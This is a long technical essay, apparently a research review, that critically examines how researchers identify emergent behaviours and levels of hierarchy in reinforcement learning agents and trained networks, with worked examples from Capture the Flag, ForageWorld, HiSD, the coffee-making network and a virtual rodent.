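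*Flickering Emergences* explains the case for equal probabilities, which stop the result from depending on how often the system happens to visit each state, much as random assignment does in an experiment. That is a reason to treat the states equally, but it does not settle whether there are four states or two. *Consilience in Causation* reports that more than a dozen other measures of causation also show causal emergence, which makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to one formula.

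The choice of grouping also matters. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, counting the original description. Pairing A with B and C with D reduces the effective information to 0.08 bits, which loses most of what the original description captured. A search for the highest score would reject that grouping, but it would also discard every other description except the highest-scoring one.

In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel (2026) acknowledges the criticism of equal probabilities and the problem of selecting a single scale. In his revised theory, he follows a path through successively coarser descriptions and checks at each step whether causes have become more reliable and more specific to their effects. He also discards groupings that misrepresent how the fine-grained system behaves. However, his calculations still treat the states at each scale as equally likely, so the first criticism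 still largely applies.

Hoel lists applications to cellular automata (grid systems like the Game of Life), brain scans and gene networks, but none to trained reinforcement learning agents. An agent would be difficult to analyse this way because researchers would have to set its hidden state and surroundings to every possible combination equally often, including combinations that never occur in play. Neither the football study nor the hide-and-seek study reports such a calculation, so their use of "emergent" does not establish that "defending against ramps" is a better causal description than one in terms of single actions.

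### Emergent exploration with an explanation

An emergent behaviour can still have a good explanation. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning (SGCRL). This algorithm gives the agent one state to reach, such as a place in a maze, and no reward or other feedback on progress. The agent still explores well, even without a bonus for visiting new places.

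The algorithm learns a vector ψ(s), a list of numbers, to represent each state s. Training makes the representation of a state and action resemble those of the states that follow, and differ from those of unrelated states. The similarity between a state and the goal g is

$$\psi(s)^{\top}\psi(g)$$

which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, if training has aligned the representations as intended, the agent in effect maximises the discounted sum of this similarity. It acts as a reward that nobody wrote down.

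At the start, almost every state looks like the goal to the agent, so it may head for almost any of them. When it passes through some states without finding the goal, training makes them look less like the goal, because what they share with it does not help to predict the next state, and the algorithm uses its limited vectors for differences that do. The agent then heads for states that still resemble the goal, which tend to be unvisited. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful route become more similar to it, and the agent repeats the route.

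Bastankhah and colleagues tested whether effective exploration needed a neural network by building a tabular model, which stores one vector for each state in a table. They gave the model the rules for how actions change the state and let it solve the Towers of Hanoi. It explored effectively. Before it reached the goal, the states it visited most became the least similar to the goal, and afterwards the relationship reversed.

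The researchers then replaced the vectors with a table with a separate similarity score for every pair of states. This version needed about 100 times as many samples. The exploration therefore depends on compact vectors that many comparisons share, not on the neural network or the training objective alone. A network still helps in continuous mazes, where lowering the similarity of one state also lowers that of its neighbours.

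Interventions on the full algorithm also support this account. When the researchers gave a patch of one room the goal's representation, the agent often went there, even detouring to it on successful trips to the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, the agent found routes around it. The results also let us say more precisely that when the agent "explores", it looks for states that resemble its goal, and it covers new ground because unvisited states still resemble the goal.

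No designer rewarded this exploration, so it remains unspecified, but predicting its broad pattern no longer requires a simulation. The agent's exact path through a maze may still be weakly emergent. The explanation covers only one algorithm on goal-reaching tasks, and the proof that visited states lose their similarity assumes a simplified setting where the goal's representation stays fixed. Exploration by an agent that earns rewards for food, as in ForageWorld, could have a different cause.

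## Finding levels in recordings of behaviour

The explanation of exploration in SGCRL starts from the learning algorithm and works towards the behaviour. For most agents nobody has such an explanation, so researchers go the other way, from recordings of play up to skills and strategies. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the features, which are the facts about each moment that the analysis will use.
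2. Choose a time window, which is the length of play to treat as one item.
3. Cut the recordings into segments, or sort the windows into clusters of similar ones.
4. Name the segments or clusters.
5. Validate the result against something other than the clusters themselves.

Any of the first four steps can put a level into the results that the agent's behaviour does not have.

### How an analysis can create levels

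The recorded features limit what an observer can find. If an observer of the cow episode records only the direction of each move, the sidestep at steps 12 to 15 looks like any other walk upwards. If the observer also records whether a zombie is in view, a clustering program will probably separate those four steps from the rest, even for the agent that merely turns after twelve steps.

The coarseness of the features also affects which behaviours form separate groups. Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, trained three pursuers to catch an evader on a flat, empty field. They tested the evader against these pursuers and against four teams of simple programs, which headed either for the evader's current position or for a point where they could intercept it. They divided the field into a grid and measured how long the evader spent in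 each square during each of 5,000 episodes. With a 5-by-5 grid, the episodes against the trained pursuers formed their own group. With a 20-by-20 or 100-by-100 grid, that group merged with one of the others.

Sharma and colleagues preferred the 5-by-5 grid because it separated the groups best. This choice was defensible because they knew which team the evader had faced in each episode. If an analyst without that knowledge adjusts the grid until distinct groups appear, the groups are partly a result of those adjustments. The counts also leave out the order of events, so an evader that circles clockwise and one that circles anticlockwise can produce the same map.

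Dividing the log into windows of fixed length causes a similar problem. If the observer of the cow episode uses windows of seven steps, the second window runs from step 7 to step 13 and mixes the end of the walk with the start of the sidestep. A pattern much shorter than the window gets lost when the window is averaged, and a much longer one is split across several windows.

Many clustering programs return as many clusters as the analyst requests, whether or not the data contain natural groups. If an agent's distance from its base is spread evenly between 0 and 60 cells, a request for three clusters will give roughly 0 to 20, 20 to 40 and 40 to 60, and an analyst might name them "defending", "patrolling" and "attacking". Grouping these clusters into larger ones would produce a second level just as automatically.

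Cluster names often imply a purpose that the features do not contain. A cluster might be named "defending the flag" when its features show only that the agent is near its own flag with an opponent in view. Evidence that the agent is there to defend the flag has to come from elsewhere, such as a counterfactual test like the one used for enemy avoidance.

### Tactics in Capture the Flag

Capture the Flag is a convenient game for trying the procedure because people who play it already have names for its tactics. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained DeepMind's agents to play the game and then clustered recordings of their play. Each team tries to take the other's flag and carry it back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. A player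 can tag an opponent to send them back to base. If the opponent was carrying a flag, the flag drops to the ground and becomes "stray".

The agents received only the pixels on the screen and the points they had scored. Fifteen times a second, or 4,500 times a game, each agent picked one of 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging. The main agent had two linked recurrent networks. One updated its hidden state at every step and the other once every 5 to 20 steps. The policy was still flat, because the slower network influenced the choice of primitive action without selecting from a list of skills.

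For each agent they analysed, the researchers recorded 1,000 games against scripted opponents. They described every step with 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent was in its own base, whether it could see its teammate and whether a flag was stray. Each two-second window covered 30 steps, which gave 30 × 56 = 1,680 zeros and ones. A neural network called a variational autoencoder learned to compress each window into 128 numbers and reconstruct it from them. The researchers then fitted 32 overlapping Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to 400,000 compressed windows and treated each distribution as a type of behaviour.

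The share of time an agent spends in each of the 32 clusters gives what Jaderberg and colleagues call a behavioural fingerprint. They compared fingerprints using the Hellinger distance. If two players spend shares p_i and q_i of their time in cluster i, it is

$$H = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

which is 0 for identical fingerprints and 1 for players that have no cluster in common. The human fingerprint was closest to that of the main agent after 200,000 games of training, less than halfway to the full 450,000.

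Three of the clusters changed in different ways during training:

- **Opponent base camping** means waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. The main agent discovered it early. Among the trained agents, the researchers saw it only in those with the two-timescale network.
- **Teammate following** became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared.
- **Home base defence** became most common towards the end.

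Studying only the finished agent would have missed most of the teammate following. The base camping result suggests that a slowly changing hidden state helps an agent keep waiting. However, the agents with this network also collected more flags, scoring 37 per match in a version of the game without opponents, compared with 23 for otherwise similar agents with a single timescale. An agent that captures fewer flags has fewer occasions to wait for one, although this would not easily explain why it never waits. A fairer comparison would count how often each agent waits when it is in the opponents' base and the flag is missing.

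A change in the rewards may have caused the rise in home defence. Each agent learned how much reward to give itself for each of 13 kinds of game event, and the penalty for a capture by the opponents doubled over training. Defence increased over the same period, but the researchers did not test whether it would still increase with the penalty held fixed.

The features already recorded bases, flags and teammates, so clusters about them were almost bound to appear. Another cluster, "respawning", covers the time when a tagged player is waiting to return and cannot move, which reflects a rule of the game rather than a tactic. A two-second window is also too short to show that an agent is waiting for something, and Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate base camping as a sequence of four stages. The clusters are therefore closer to skills or parts of skills than to strategies. Evidence for a strategy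 would have to come from how the agent orders them in different situations.

### Probes for knowledge of the game

Jaderberg and colleagues also checked whether the agents' hidden states contained the information such tactics require. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 binary features. For each feature, they used 4.5 million game situations to train a probe (a logistic regression) to predict the answer from the hidden state, then tested it on episodes it had not seen.

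Each probe was measured by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random moment when the answer is yes than to a random moment when it is no. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent. The probe for "both flags are stray" had an AUC of 91 per cent on the main agent and 70 per cent on an agent trained against copies of itself. A player rarely sees both flags at once, so an agent would usually have to remember or work out whether both are stray.

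The two agents differed in their networks, training partners and rewards, so the 21-point gap cannot be attributed to the two timescales alone. The researchers also ran the probes on an untrained network as a baseline for what a hidden state retains without training. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but the agent may not use it when choosing an action.

### Exploration and revisiting in ForageWorld

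The ForageWorld study combines the same two methods, clustering and probes, in a game where the agent has to find its own food. Simmons-Edler and colleagues built it from Craftax, a faster and larger version of Crafter. The map is new in every episode. Cows appear at fixed places and wander off, and since they are limited in number, an agent that eats at one patch must eventually leave and may return later. Lakes never run dry. Predators chase the agent when they can see it. At each step, the reward is

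$$R = 0.1\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{4}\text{sign}(x_i - 5)\right)$$

where the four values x_i are the agent's health, food, water and energy. The agent earns 0.5 if all four are above 5, and 0.2 less for each one below 5. Nothing in the formula rewards exploring or returning to a known patch.

Trained agents began each episode by moving around their starting point in gradually widening loops that came to cover most of the map. They then started returning to patches they had found, often by direct routes, while continuing to explore. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare this change to the behaviour of mice in an unfamiliar maze.

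Any agent would show some of this sequence. Every cell is new at the start of an episode, so even a random walker covers less new ground and crosses its own path more often as time passes. The direct routes are better evidence of two phases. Agents without memory are also a useful comparison, since they got stuck in small loops.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues clustered agents' step sizes and turning angles over a moving window of seven steps and identified three movement states, which they call short-, mid- and long-range. When they then checked what else was happening in each state, mid-range movement often coincided with the presence of a predator, and short-range movement with eating. The clustering used no information about predators or food, so it did not build in these links, as a feature such as "predator in view" would have. The purpose of the mid-range state remains unclear. The researchers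 suggest evasion or scanning, but agents might simply meet more predators when they move this way.

Behaviour also changed during training. At first, agents stayed close to their starting point, which the researchers call "fishing". After about 20,000 of roughly 46,000 training iterations (rounds of collecting play and updating the network), the agents abruptly began to travel farther, balance food and water better and make tools much more often. They also began to improve gradually at defending themselves against predators.

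This date is uncertain for two reasons. The researchers logged the agents only once every 2,048 iterations, so a change spread over 2,000 iterations would look like a single jump. The settings for the standard agent also place pruning at step 20,000. Pruning removes a network's smallest weights, in this case until about 90 per cent of the weights are gone. Pruning may not explain the shift, because agents with and without it earned similar rewards, but the best check would be whether unpruned agents changed their behaviour at the same point.

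### Choosing a patch

To find out how agents select a patch to revisit, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a regression to 7,978 observations from five agents. They took the moment of choice to be 50 steps before the agent ate at a patch. The model estimates the probability that the agent chose a given patch as

$$P(\text{chosen}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_7x_7)}}$$

where the x values describe the patch's history and the b values are the fitted coefficients. (The model also adjusts for differences between agents.)

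| History of the patch | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.60 |
| Cows seen there | +0.53 |
| Error in the agent's estimate of its own position | +0.09 |
| Encounters with predators | −0.09 |
| Earlier eating | −0.08 |
| Time spent there | −0.06 |
| Earlier drinking | +0.01 |

A positive coefficient means that a higher value makes the agent more likely to choose the patch. All the coefficients except the one for drinking are statistically significant. A one-unit increase in cows seen multiplies the odds of choosing the patch by e^0.53, or about 1.7. The main text describes a mild preference for patches where the agent had spent longer, but the coefficient for time spent is negative, which implies the opposite.

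Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that the agents use memory to weigh several goals. The two largest coefficients have simpler explanations. Recently visited patches tend to be close by, and the model has no variable for distance, so an agent that always went to the nearest patch could produce the first result. The second could arise because the researchers identified choices by where the agent ate, and an agent wandering at random would eat more often at patches with more cows without choosing them. Applying the same regression to a random walker would show how much of each coefficient comes from the method.

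The model also leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. The reported fit implies that it gave the actual outcomes an average probability (geometric mean) of 0.53, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. The agents may really have avoided patches with predators, but this avoidance accounts for very little of where they went.

### Does a predictable future mean a plan?

The study's most ambitious claim is that agents without a built-in model of the world can show planning-like behaviour. Part of the evidence comes from probes that predict the agent's position, relative to its starting point, from its 512-number hidden state. Their predictions were better than chance for 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. The researchers trained each probe on the first three quarters of an episode and tested it on the last quarter.

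The standard agents had help with this. During training, they had to output an estimate of their current position as well as an action, and a second objective penalised the squared error:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert^2\right]$$

where p_t is the true position at step t and p̂_t the estimate. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this objective, the accuracy of the probes fell to chance. The agents' sense of position is therefore not emergent in the first sense above, because the designers specified it in training.

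The same experiment makes it doubtful that the agents' movements depended on this information. Agents trained without the objective did worse on large maps, so tracking position seems to help, but their patterns of movement changed very little. If the agents had planned their widening loops and return trips using a stored position, these movements should have been disrupted when the position could no longer be read from the hidden state. The agents may still have stored their position in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or they may have found their way by simpler means.

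Even an accurate prediction of the agent's future position would not show that the agent has a plan. The researchers used the average distance that agents travel as their baseline for chance, and a probe can beat this baseline using only the agent's current position. An agent at the eastern edge of the map, for example, cannot go any farther east. Similarly, if an agent always walks the same loop out of habit, its current position is enough to predict where it will be in 50 steps, though it has no plan to go there.

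A plan should change when the agent learns something that affects its destination. Researchers could show an agent that a distant patch is now empty and then return it to the same spot. If the probe's forecast changed before the agent moved, and the agent then went somewhere else, habit would be a much poorer explanation for its behaviour.

### From segments to a hierarchy

The clusters in these two studies form a single level. The program HiSD divides recorded play into skills and also searches for larger units made of those skills. In *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) give it only what the player saw, not the key presses or rewards. The analyst has to specify K, the maximum number of skills.

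In the first stage, the program assigns each moment t to a skill k. It searches for a table of assignments Γ that minimises

$$\langle C, \Gamma\rangle + \alpha R(\Gamma) + \lambda D(\Gamma)$$

The first term is the total mismatch between each image and the typical image for its skill. R penalizes assigning nearby moments to different skills, which prevents the labels from switching rapidly. D penalizes departures from a target frequency for each skill, usually the same for all skills. R and D therefore encode the analyst's assumptions about how long skills last and how often they occur.

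In the second stage, HiSD shortens each run of identical labels to one symbol, then uses the Sequitur algorithm to build a grammar. Whenever a pair of neighbouring symbols appears twice, Sequitur replaces it with a new symbol. For example, the sequence "wood, table, stone, wood, table" becomes "A, stone, A", where A stands for "wood, table". New symbols can also form pairs, which produces higher levels.

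This resembles the search for the shortest description, but Sequitur adds a unit even when the total description gets no shorter. Replacing two copies of a pair saves two symbols, and defining the replacement uses two. A unit in the hierarchy may therefore represent a sequence that was repeated only once.

Harvey and colleagues tested HiSD on 500 recordings for each of several tasks. In Craftax, the recordings came from a planning program, on maps without monsters, animals or hunger. In Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building in a 3D world, they came from models that OpenAI had pretrained on gameplay videos. These recordings contained more wandering and wasted actions than those from Craftax.

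To score the results, the researchers generated reference labels from changes in the inventory and logs of the player's interactions. They treated each type of event, such as gathering wood or making a table, as marking one skill. A high score therefore means that HiSD can recover the approach to each event, including where it starts and ends. HiSD could get no credit for finding a skill that leaves no record in the inventory or logs, such as sidestepping a zombie.

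The main measure is intersection over union. For each skill, it divides the number of steps that both the program and the labels mark as that skill by the number that either marks. If the program marks steps 1 to 10 as "wood" and the labels mark steps 6 to 15, the score is 5/15, or 33 per cent. The table compares HiSD with two earlier programs, CompILE and OMPN, over five runs each. Both earlier programs had access to the players' actions and the correct order of the sub-tasks.

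| Task | HiSD | CompILE | OMPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax: collect wood and stone | 63% | 76% | 75% |
| Craftax: stone pickaxe, fixed order | 66% | 45% | 30% |
| Craftax: stone pickaxe, varying order | 59% | 32% | 27% |
| Craftax: mixed tasks | 62% | 56% | 49% |
| Minecraft: 44 skills | 31% | 6% | 14% |
| Minecraft: 14 broader skills | 38% | 6% | 14% |

HiSD did best on every task except the simplest, although its lead over CompILE on the mixed tasks is within the margin of error. In Minecraft, some of the gap may come from how the researchers set up the older programs. They had to convert the controls into 2,385 separate actions, and they chose the programs' settings by hand instead of searching for good ones.

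HiSD's hierarchies were less convincing. In the fixed-order pickaxe task, Sequitur produced a single three-level tree from the reference labels, while HiSD produced 36 different trees with an average depth of six. Harvey and colleagues find HiSD's deeper trees more informative, but the skills always occur in the same order, so the extra levels probably come from errors in the first stage. In Minecraft, HiSD gave each of the 500 episodes its own tree, even with the broader skills, while the reference labels gave 151 different trees. The researchers acknowledge that Sequitur treats two nearly identical sequences as different, so it cannot correct for such errors.

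They also converted the skills into options and gave them to a new agent that had to make a wooden pickaxe in Craftax. The agent with HiSD's hierarchy learned to do this almost perfectly within about 30,000 steps. An agent with the skills alone did less well, and one with only primitive actions failed. This is good evidence that the hierarchy helps a learner, but not that the players who made the recordings had it.

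### Checking the clusters

Agreement with labels is the most common form of validation, and the result can depend on the measure. In the Minecraft task with 44 skills, OMPN labelled 54 per cent of frames correctly and HiSD labelled 38 per cent when the researchers matched skills within each episode. But HiSD scored much higher on intersection over union. A few common skills fill most of the frames, so a program can label many frames correctly while missing the rare skills almost entirely.

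Clusters should also stay much the same when the analyst changes details that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed or the exact window length. HiSD is sensitive to K, at least in the one seed for which Harvey and colleagues report it. In the fixed-order pickaxe task, it scored 78 per cent with the correct K of 5, 40 per cent with 4 and 47 per cent with 6, but 76 per cent with 7. An analyst who didn't already know the number of skills would find it hard to choose K. An analyst could check the Capture the Flag clusters by repeating the analysis with windows of one and four seconds and seeing whether home defence still rises late in training.

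Agreement between two runs needs a correction for chance. If each run puts 90 per cent of windows into one cluster and the rest into another, two unrelated runs will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of windows.

A more demanding check is whether the clusters help to predict behaviour that the analyst held back. The held-back part should consist of whole episodes, since neighbouring windows are so alike that predicting one from the other is easy. The benefit of a cluster label can be expressed as the average of

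$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{next behaviour} \mid \text{features, label})}{P(\text{next behaviour} \mid \text{features})}$$

Suppose a prediction from the features alone gives an agent a 50 per cent chance of still being in its base ten seconds later, but the agent is still there in 80 per cent of windows labelled "home defence". The label then adds 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or 0.28 bits of information per window. A label that adds no information may still be a convenient summary, but it doesn't help the analyst predict what the agent will do any better than the features alone.

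People can find predictable patterns that the features miss. Two professional games testers practised against two of Jaderberg and colleagues' agents on one complicated map. After six hours they could win consistently, because they had worked out the agents' preferred routes and avoided them. Routes are not among the 56 features. The testers' knowledge did not carry over to new maps, and they won only 25 per cent of the time when the map changed every game.

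Finally, researchers can run the whole analysis on data that should not contain the behaviour. A random agent will sometimes wander into the opponents' base while the flag is missing, and the program will label this as base camping. The trained agent's base camping is evidence of a tactic only to the extent that it exceeds the random agent's. For a hierarchy, researchers can shuffle the order of the skills within each episode, which preserves the frequency of each skill but destroys any larger pattern.

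Sequitur would find a hierarchy in the shuffled data too. With five skills, and no skill directly following itself, only 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs are possible. Any set of recordings with more than 20 such pairs must repeat one, and Sequitur will turn it into a higher-level unit. The real recordings should therefore be judged by whether they yield a much shorter grammar than the shuffled ones.

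## Whether the levels exist inside the trained network

Even when an agent's recordings yield a much shorter grammar than shuffled ones, the grammar describes only what the agent did. An observer might still try to draw a conclusion about the network, with an argument like this:

1. A hierarchy of strategies, skills and actions describes the agent's behaviour well.
2. If a hierarchy describes behaviour well, the mechanism that produces the behaviour has the same structure.
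3. Therefore, the agent's network contains a hierarchy.

The second premise is true by design for an agent with built-in options, but it could be false of a flat policy's network. Psychologists have long argued over the same claim about people, and a small network that performs a coffee-making task is a counterexample to one version of it.

### Making coffee without subroutines

In 1951, Karl Lashley pointed out that people can't choose each action from the previous one alone, because the same action is followed by different actions on different occasions. He concluded that people must also represent the larger sequence, in what he called a schema. Most later models gave each schema its own unit. In a model of coffee-making that Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice published in 2000, the lowest units stand for simple actions and the units above them for progressively larger parts of the task.

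Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, trained a recurrent network without any such units. It had a single hidden layer of 50 units. At each step, the network received a description of the object it was looking at and the object it was holding, and chose one of 19 actions, such as "pour", "stir" or "fixate-spoon" (which turns its gaze to the spoon). It learned four versions of making coffee, with the sugar added before or after the cream and taken from a packet or a bowl, and two versions of making tea with sugar. The longest sequence took dozens of steps.

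The current input often does not determine the right action. At each moment in this table, the network's input represents a cup of brown liquid in view and a spoon in hand.

| State of the task | Correct next action |
|---|---|
| The coffee grounds are in the cup but not stirred | Stir |
| The grounds are stirred in, and sugar comes next | Look at the sugar |
| The coffee has sugar but still needs cream | Look at the cream carton |
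| The tea has sugar and is ready to drink | Put down the spoon |

Botvinick and Plaut tested the trained network 300 times. Each action changed the simulated objects in front of it. They instructed it to make coffee in 100 runs and tea in another 100, and gave no instruction in the other 100. The instruction was visible only at the first step, so the network had to retain it. It made no errors. Without an instruction, it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times.

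To find out how the network kept track of its task, the researchers plotted its hidden activity at each step as a point in two dimensions, preserving the distances between the original patterns as far as possible. The network added sugar from a packet using exactly the same actions and inputs whether it was making tea or coffee. The points for the two tasks traced paths of similar shape, but the tea path lay slightly to one side of the coffee path. The activity during cream-adding shifted in the same way, depending on whether the cup already contained sugar. The same 50 units therefore carried information about the current action, the subtask and the whole task at once.

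This arrangement easily handles routines that vary. Botvinick and Plaut give the example of a waiter serving three customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls. A model with one unit per routine needs either a single sugar unit, which can't represent the difference, or several, which don't represent what the routines have in common. A network retrained on the three orders made all of them without errors, and its patterns of activity were similar for the steps they shared.

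If "the same structure" means a separate part for each unit of behaviour, the coffee network refutes the second premise. But the network responds to identical inputs by looking for the cream in one case and putting down the spoon in the other, so its hidden activity must differ between the two cases. A weaker version of the premise is therefore still true: any network that behaves this way must carry information about the larger task in some form.

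*A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* argues that the network's way of learning is implausible and that the model cannot account for the goal-directedness of human behaviour. The network learned by comparing each of its actions with the correct one for that step, so it received no reward for making a drinkable cup of coffee. These are serious objections to a theory of human behaviour, but the general premise still fails, because a single network can refute it. The objections do limit what we can infer about agents trained by reward, which might develop separate parts more often.

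Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, replied by comparing the network with their own, more traditional model, in which schemas and goals help to cause behaviour. They read Botvinick and Plaut as claiming that, at least in routine behaviour, schemas and goals are epiphenomenal, meaning they are by-products that do not affect behaviour.

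The two sides can agree that the coffee network has no sugar unit and still disagree about causes. The shift between its tea and coffee patterns must affect its actions, because nothing else could make it act differently on the same input. On Botvinick and Plaut's account, the network has no part that researchers could remove to eliminate only sugar-adding. They disrupted the hidden activity with random noise, which produced errors like people's absent-minded slips and, with more noise, errors like those of patients with apraxia, who struggle with everyday sequences of actions. But noise spread over all the units disturbs every level of the task together, so it cannot show whether one level has a part of its own.

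Researchers can use interruptions to compare such models with people. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) had people make coffee repeatedly, interrupted them often, and confirmed a prediction about the effect of interruptions at the end of a subtask. They argue that the result favours some models of sequential behaviour over others. Interrupting behaviour at the right moments can therefore provide some evidence about its mechanism, and in an artificial network researchers can also disturb the mechanism directly.

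### Three grades of evidence

Researchers who look inside a network can find evidence of three strengths.

| Evidence | What researchers show | How it could arise without a working level |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | A probe can read the current skill or goal from the network's activity | The network retains the information but does not use it |
| Timescale | Some units change slowly, along with goals, and others quickly, along with movements | The inputs or the network's design already separate slow from fast |
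| Control | Changing the activity changes the behaviour as a hypothesis predicts | The change damages the network, and the damage happens to look like the prediction |

Decoding is weak evidence by itself that the levels exist inside the network, because the network's behaviour can guarantee that decoding succeeds. The coffee network's activity had to differ between tea and coffee at the spoon step, so a sufficiently flexible probe was bound to find the difference. Researchers can learn from such a probe where the information is and how easy it is to read, but not whether the network has a unit for making tea.

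A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the skill. Suppose a probe correctly identifies whether the agent is approaching a cow in 90 per cent of steps. If the agent approaches a cow in 90 per cent of the steps in which it can see one, and never otherwise, a probe that detects only "cow in view" would be at least as accurate. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe only on steps with a cow in view, and by comparing it with a second probe trained on the raw observations. Even a probe that passes both checks may have found information that the agent does not use, as may have happened with position in ForageWorld.

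Evidence from timescales also shows that the network processes slow and fast information differently, but slow units can easily arise without a hierarchy. For example, an agent's food level falls slowly, so a unit that copies it will also change slowly. Designers can also build this difference in timescale into the network, as they did with the two linked networks in the Capture the Flag agents.

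Controlling an agent's behaviour by changing its network's activity is the strongest kind of evidence, but only if the researcher predicts a specific result. Almost any large change to the activity will disrupt behaviour. But if a researcher inserts the pattern for "go to the cow" while the agent is heading for a lake, and the agent turns and walks to the cow, damage is a poor explanation. The test is more convincing if the same pattern works from many starting points, and if patterns of equal size but random direction do not have the same effect.

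### A simulated rodent with slow and fast layers

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, looked for all three kinds of evidence in one network. They built a simulated rat from measurements of real ones, with 38 controllable degrees of freedom, a camera on its head and senses of touch, balance and posture. One network learned four tasks:

- running along a corridor and jumping over gaps, with reward for keeping to a target speed
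- collecting blue orbs in a maze, with reward for each orb
- climbing out of a hilly bowl, with more reward farther from the centre
- tapping an orb with a forepaw and tapping it again 800 milliseconds later, with a tolerance of 100 milliseconds either way

Nothing in the input named the task, so the network had to recognise it from what the rat saw.

The network has two main parts, both recurrent. The core receives the images and input from the body's senses, and is trained to predict future reward. The policy receives the core's output and direct input from the senses, and produces the movements. Merel and colleagues trained versions with one, two or three policy layers.

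They recorded 25 trials of each task. The core's units typically rose and fell over 1 to 10 seconds, while those in the policy layers varied within less than a second. To find out what the layers encoded, the researchers sorted moments of behaviour into 50 clusters and averaged each layer's activity over each cluster. They then made two tables for every pair of clusters, one of how similar the layer's activity was and one of how similar the behaviour was. If K_ij and L_ij are the entries for clusters i and j, after adjusting for the averages, the match between the tables is

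$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

This index, called centred kernel alignment, is 1 if the tables are the same apart from scale. A layer that encodes movement should have similar activity during two kinds of running, because the movements are similar, and different activity when the rat stands up on its hind legs, because that movement is quite different.

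The policy layers matched fast movement (5 to 25 cycles per second) better than the core did, and the core matched slow movement (0.3 to 5 cycles per second) better than fast movement. In networks with three policy layers, the first layer encoded slow features better and the last encoded fast ones better. Merel and colleagues describe this as "somewhat consistent with the emergence of a hierarchy of behavioral abstraction".

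The hedge is appropriate because even the last policy layer, next to the motor output, did not strongly encode the forces or the details of the movements. The split between the core and the policy is also partly built in. Training adjusted the core only to predict reward, and blocked the signals that would have adjusted it to produce better movements. A part trained to predict reward over long periods will probably change slowly. Merel and colleagues acknowledge that the roles they found fit the training objectives.

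The ordering within the policy is better evidence, since all three layers were trained to produce movement. But the design may have encouraged this too. The first policy layer is closest to the slow core and the last is closest to the motors, so some ordering from slow to fast would be unsurprising. Training the same layers with a fast-changing core would show how much the core contributes to this ordering.

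The policy also seems to reuse patterns of activity across tasks, as one would expect of skills. Its activity during running was similar in different tasks, whereas the core's activity was largely distinct for each task. Networks with only one policy layer reused patterns the most, which Merel and colleagues attribute to these networks' smaller capacity. If that is right, a larger network trained on the same tasks might reuse patterns less.

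Between the first tap and the second, individual units reached peak activity one after another, together covering the whole interval. The network's activity also contained rotations, in which it cycled through a repeating series of patterns. The fastest rotation in the policy followed the rat's stride, and the next fastest followed the two-tap sequence. In the core, one rotation accompanied the approach to a reward, and another accompanied the slower change from running to tapping.

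To test whether particular units control behaviour, Merel and colleagues held selected units at their average activity between the two taps. They chose units whose activity changed most during a particular movement, such as a spinning jump that one trained network used to reach the orb. Fixing 64 of the 128 units in the last policy layer disrupted the jump. When they fixed units in the core, the rat still jumped but sometimes missed the orb. This fits the idea that the core directs a movement and the policy carries it out.

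Part of the difference has a simpler explanation. Every motor command leaves through the last policy layer, so silencing half of it should disrupt movement whatever the layer represents. Silencing units in the core has a weaker effect, but a more specific one, because the jump is otherwise normal and misses, whereas silencing policy units makes the jump itself fail. The study does not report silencing 64 randomly chosen policy units, which would have shown whether the selected units mattered more than the rest.

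Merel and colleagues also tried to produce movements. They recorded the average activity during a spin and wrote it into the network while the rat was doing the two-tap task. This sometimes made the rat spin, depending on its posture and what it was already doing. The method worked more reliably in layers closer to the motor output. In the core, it rarely caused spins and instead produced occasional dashes like those the rat made when searching the maze. These dashes are suggestive because activating "search" rather than "spin" might produce them, but they were sporadic, so the evidence for control is stronger for movements than for strategies.

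### Steering a network towards subgoals

A more recent study produced clearer evidence of control, although its network was not a reinforcement learning agent. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues trained a sequence model, the kind of network used to predict text, on recordings of expert play. It learned to predict each expert's next action and, to a varying extent, the next observation. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the expert's goals.

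The researchers used two environments. In one, the player moves on a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured cells and four walls, and must visit certain colours in order. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot does the same on a 4-by-4 grid, but each action sets the forces on its eight joints. In the first environment, a subgoal is a pair of colours that always occur together, such as colour 0 followed by colour 1, and every training task combines three subgoals. For the robot, a subgoal is a single colour.

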